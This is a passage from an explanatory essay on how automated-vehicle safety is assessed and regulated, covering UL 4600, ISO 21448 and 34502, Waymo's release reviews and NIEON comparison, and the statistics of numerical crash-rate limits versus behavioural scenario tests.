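The scenario tests show what the car does when B refuses, and the recordings show how often that happens. The simulation combines the two into a collision rate. After release, the company checks its assumptions against the fleet's logs. If more drivers refuse than the recordings suggested, the company has to reconsider its estimated collision rate, even if nobody has crashed yet. UL 4600 uses the term "safety performance indicators" for measures like the refusal rate.

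The international standard ISO 21448 deals with dangers that arise when nothing is broken, for example when a policy works as designed but misjudges B. It classifies situations as known or unknown and as safe or unsafe. Engineers are supposed to make the known unsafe situations safer and keep looking for unknown ones. California's rules use the same terms, and their description of a safety case may explain how testing covers "known unsafe and unknown unsafe scenarios".

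ISO 34502 describes how to choose test scenarios, concentrating on crashes that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. A driver who refuses to let the ego vehicle in is foreseeable, so a manufacturer should test for it. If that driver instead swerves into the ego vehicle a tenth of a second before contact, no driver could prevent the crash, and failing that test is weak evidence about the policy's safety.

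Liu and colleagues, who developed the Michigan tests, argue that such standards focus too much on the vehicle and too little on its effect on traffic. For example, a car that brakes hard may avoid one crash and cause another behind it. They also cite a study that found that more than 90% of crashes involving automated vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand, so testers shouldn't look only at unusual situations.

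Their criticism of the standards is probably too broad, because a UL 4600 safety case can include the tests they propose. Their call for independent testing is more persuasive, since the manufacturer writes the safety case and chooses most of the evidence in it, and so may leave out a weakness without meaning to.

### How Waymo decides that a version is ready

Waymo has published more about its internal process than most companies. Before it releases a new version of its software, it reviews the risk that would remain after release. Liu and colleagues note that the published approach covers three kinds of hazards:

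- Architectural hazards come from the design of the system, such as a sensor with no backup.
- Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives, such as merging too close to another car.
- In-service hazards arise once the cars are operating, such as a car that blocks a fire engine.

Waymo's evidence on behaviour includes a comparison with a model of an ideal human driver. The model, called NIEON, represents a driver who is never impaired and always watches the danger, so it resembles the "careful and competent" driver of British law. In 2022, Waymo reported simulations of reconstructed fatal crashes in which the model avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's own system avoided 75%. Those percentages would fit 10 and 12 crashes out of 16, a difference of only two. The comparison is still useful because it doesn't depend on the mileage of careful drivers. But it covers only responses to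 emergencies, and careful drivers also avoid many emergencies, for instance by leaving more room before a merge.

Outsiders can recalculate Waymo's crash rates and study how the model driver works, but they can't rerun the company's full set of scenario tests, look at the ones its system failed, or see how close a given version came to being rejected. Liu and colleagues complain that the details of companies' testing protocols are largely inaccessible. A safety case can be sound even if it is never made public, but then the public has to rely on a regulator or an independent assessor who has seen it.

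For congested traffic, Waymo could publish the number of merging scenarios it tests, how often the other drivers yield, and the share of runs in which its car collides or abandons the merge. These figures wouldn't reveal much about its software.

### Should there be a number?

Supporters of a numerical threshold want results that people can compare. In the British government's research, a respondent and a workshop participant suggested a threshold such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Liu and colleagues argue that regulators need an unbiased estimate of the overall crash rate to justify the benefits of automated vehicles.

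GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) describes a British proposal under which each manufacturer would explain how it applies the careful-driver standard. This leaves a lot to judgement, because one company could use a model of a reference driver and another a list of behaviours. Both might have good arguments, but a regulator would find it hard to say which car is safer.

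The Department for Transport decided against a numerical target in its draft, mainly for practical reasons. Early fleets are too small to produce statistically significant results, crash rates differ between types of road, and local police records can be unreliable. Crash figures also come too late, because the government has to decide on approval before the cars have driven much.

The European regulation, as adopted in 2022, gives an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though manufacturers may use other measures. By the rule of 3/n, a fleet would need to operate for 30 million hours without a death to show at 95% confidence that it meets this limit. A thousand cars driving day and night would need more than three years to accumulate those hours.

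The limit also allows more deaths per mile in slow traffic. At an average of 30 mph, it allows one death per 300 million miles, about a third of the rate for American human drivers that Kalra and Paddock used. At 5 mph, it allows one per 50 million miles, nearly twice the human rate. Deaths are probably much rarer in a jam than on average, so meeting the limit is weak evidence that a car is safe there.

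Critics also object that a good average can hide a serious fault. The policy that hits motorcyclists would meet almost any limit on total crashes. Koopman has long argued that beating the average human driver isn't enough if a car drives negligently or shifts risk onto vulnerable people. The draft British principles are partly consistent with his view, since they state that driverless cars should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users.

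A regulator could set a separate limit for each group, which would work for motorcyclists, but slowly. Over 10 million miles, average drivers would hit 2 motorcyclists and the policy would hit 5, but a car no worse than the average driver would still hit 5 or more by chance about 5% of the time. The regulator would need about 20 million miles for an 80% chance of detecting the problem, and the policy would hit around ten motorcyclists over that distance.

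A behavioural test could find the fault much sooner. If the policy moves into the motorcyclist in one out of ten staged runs, 30 runs have a 96% chance of revealing it. But this works only if someone thinks to test that situation. Crash statistics can reveal faults that nobody anticipated, so a regulator who relies only on behavioural tests gives up a useful check.

If a fixed list of test scenarios is public, a company can train its learned policy on them until it passes. Passing is then weaker evidence that the policy can handle similar situations that aren't on the list. Regulators could keep some scenarios secret or vary them for each test. They would still need numerical limits, such as how hard another car may have to brake before a merge counts as a failure.

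A behavioural test makes sense before release, when there is little road data, while a crash-rate limit becomes more practical as the fleet grows. The British scheme already requires an annual report on whether driverless cars are meeting the Act's safety aims. The government could also announce in advance which crash rates would lead it to restrict a fleet, including separate rates for motorcyclists and pedestrians. Companies would then know what they had to achieve, and the first approvals wouldn't have to wait for millions of miles of data.
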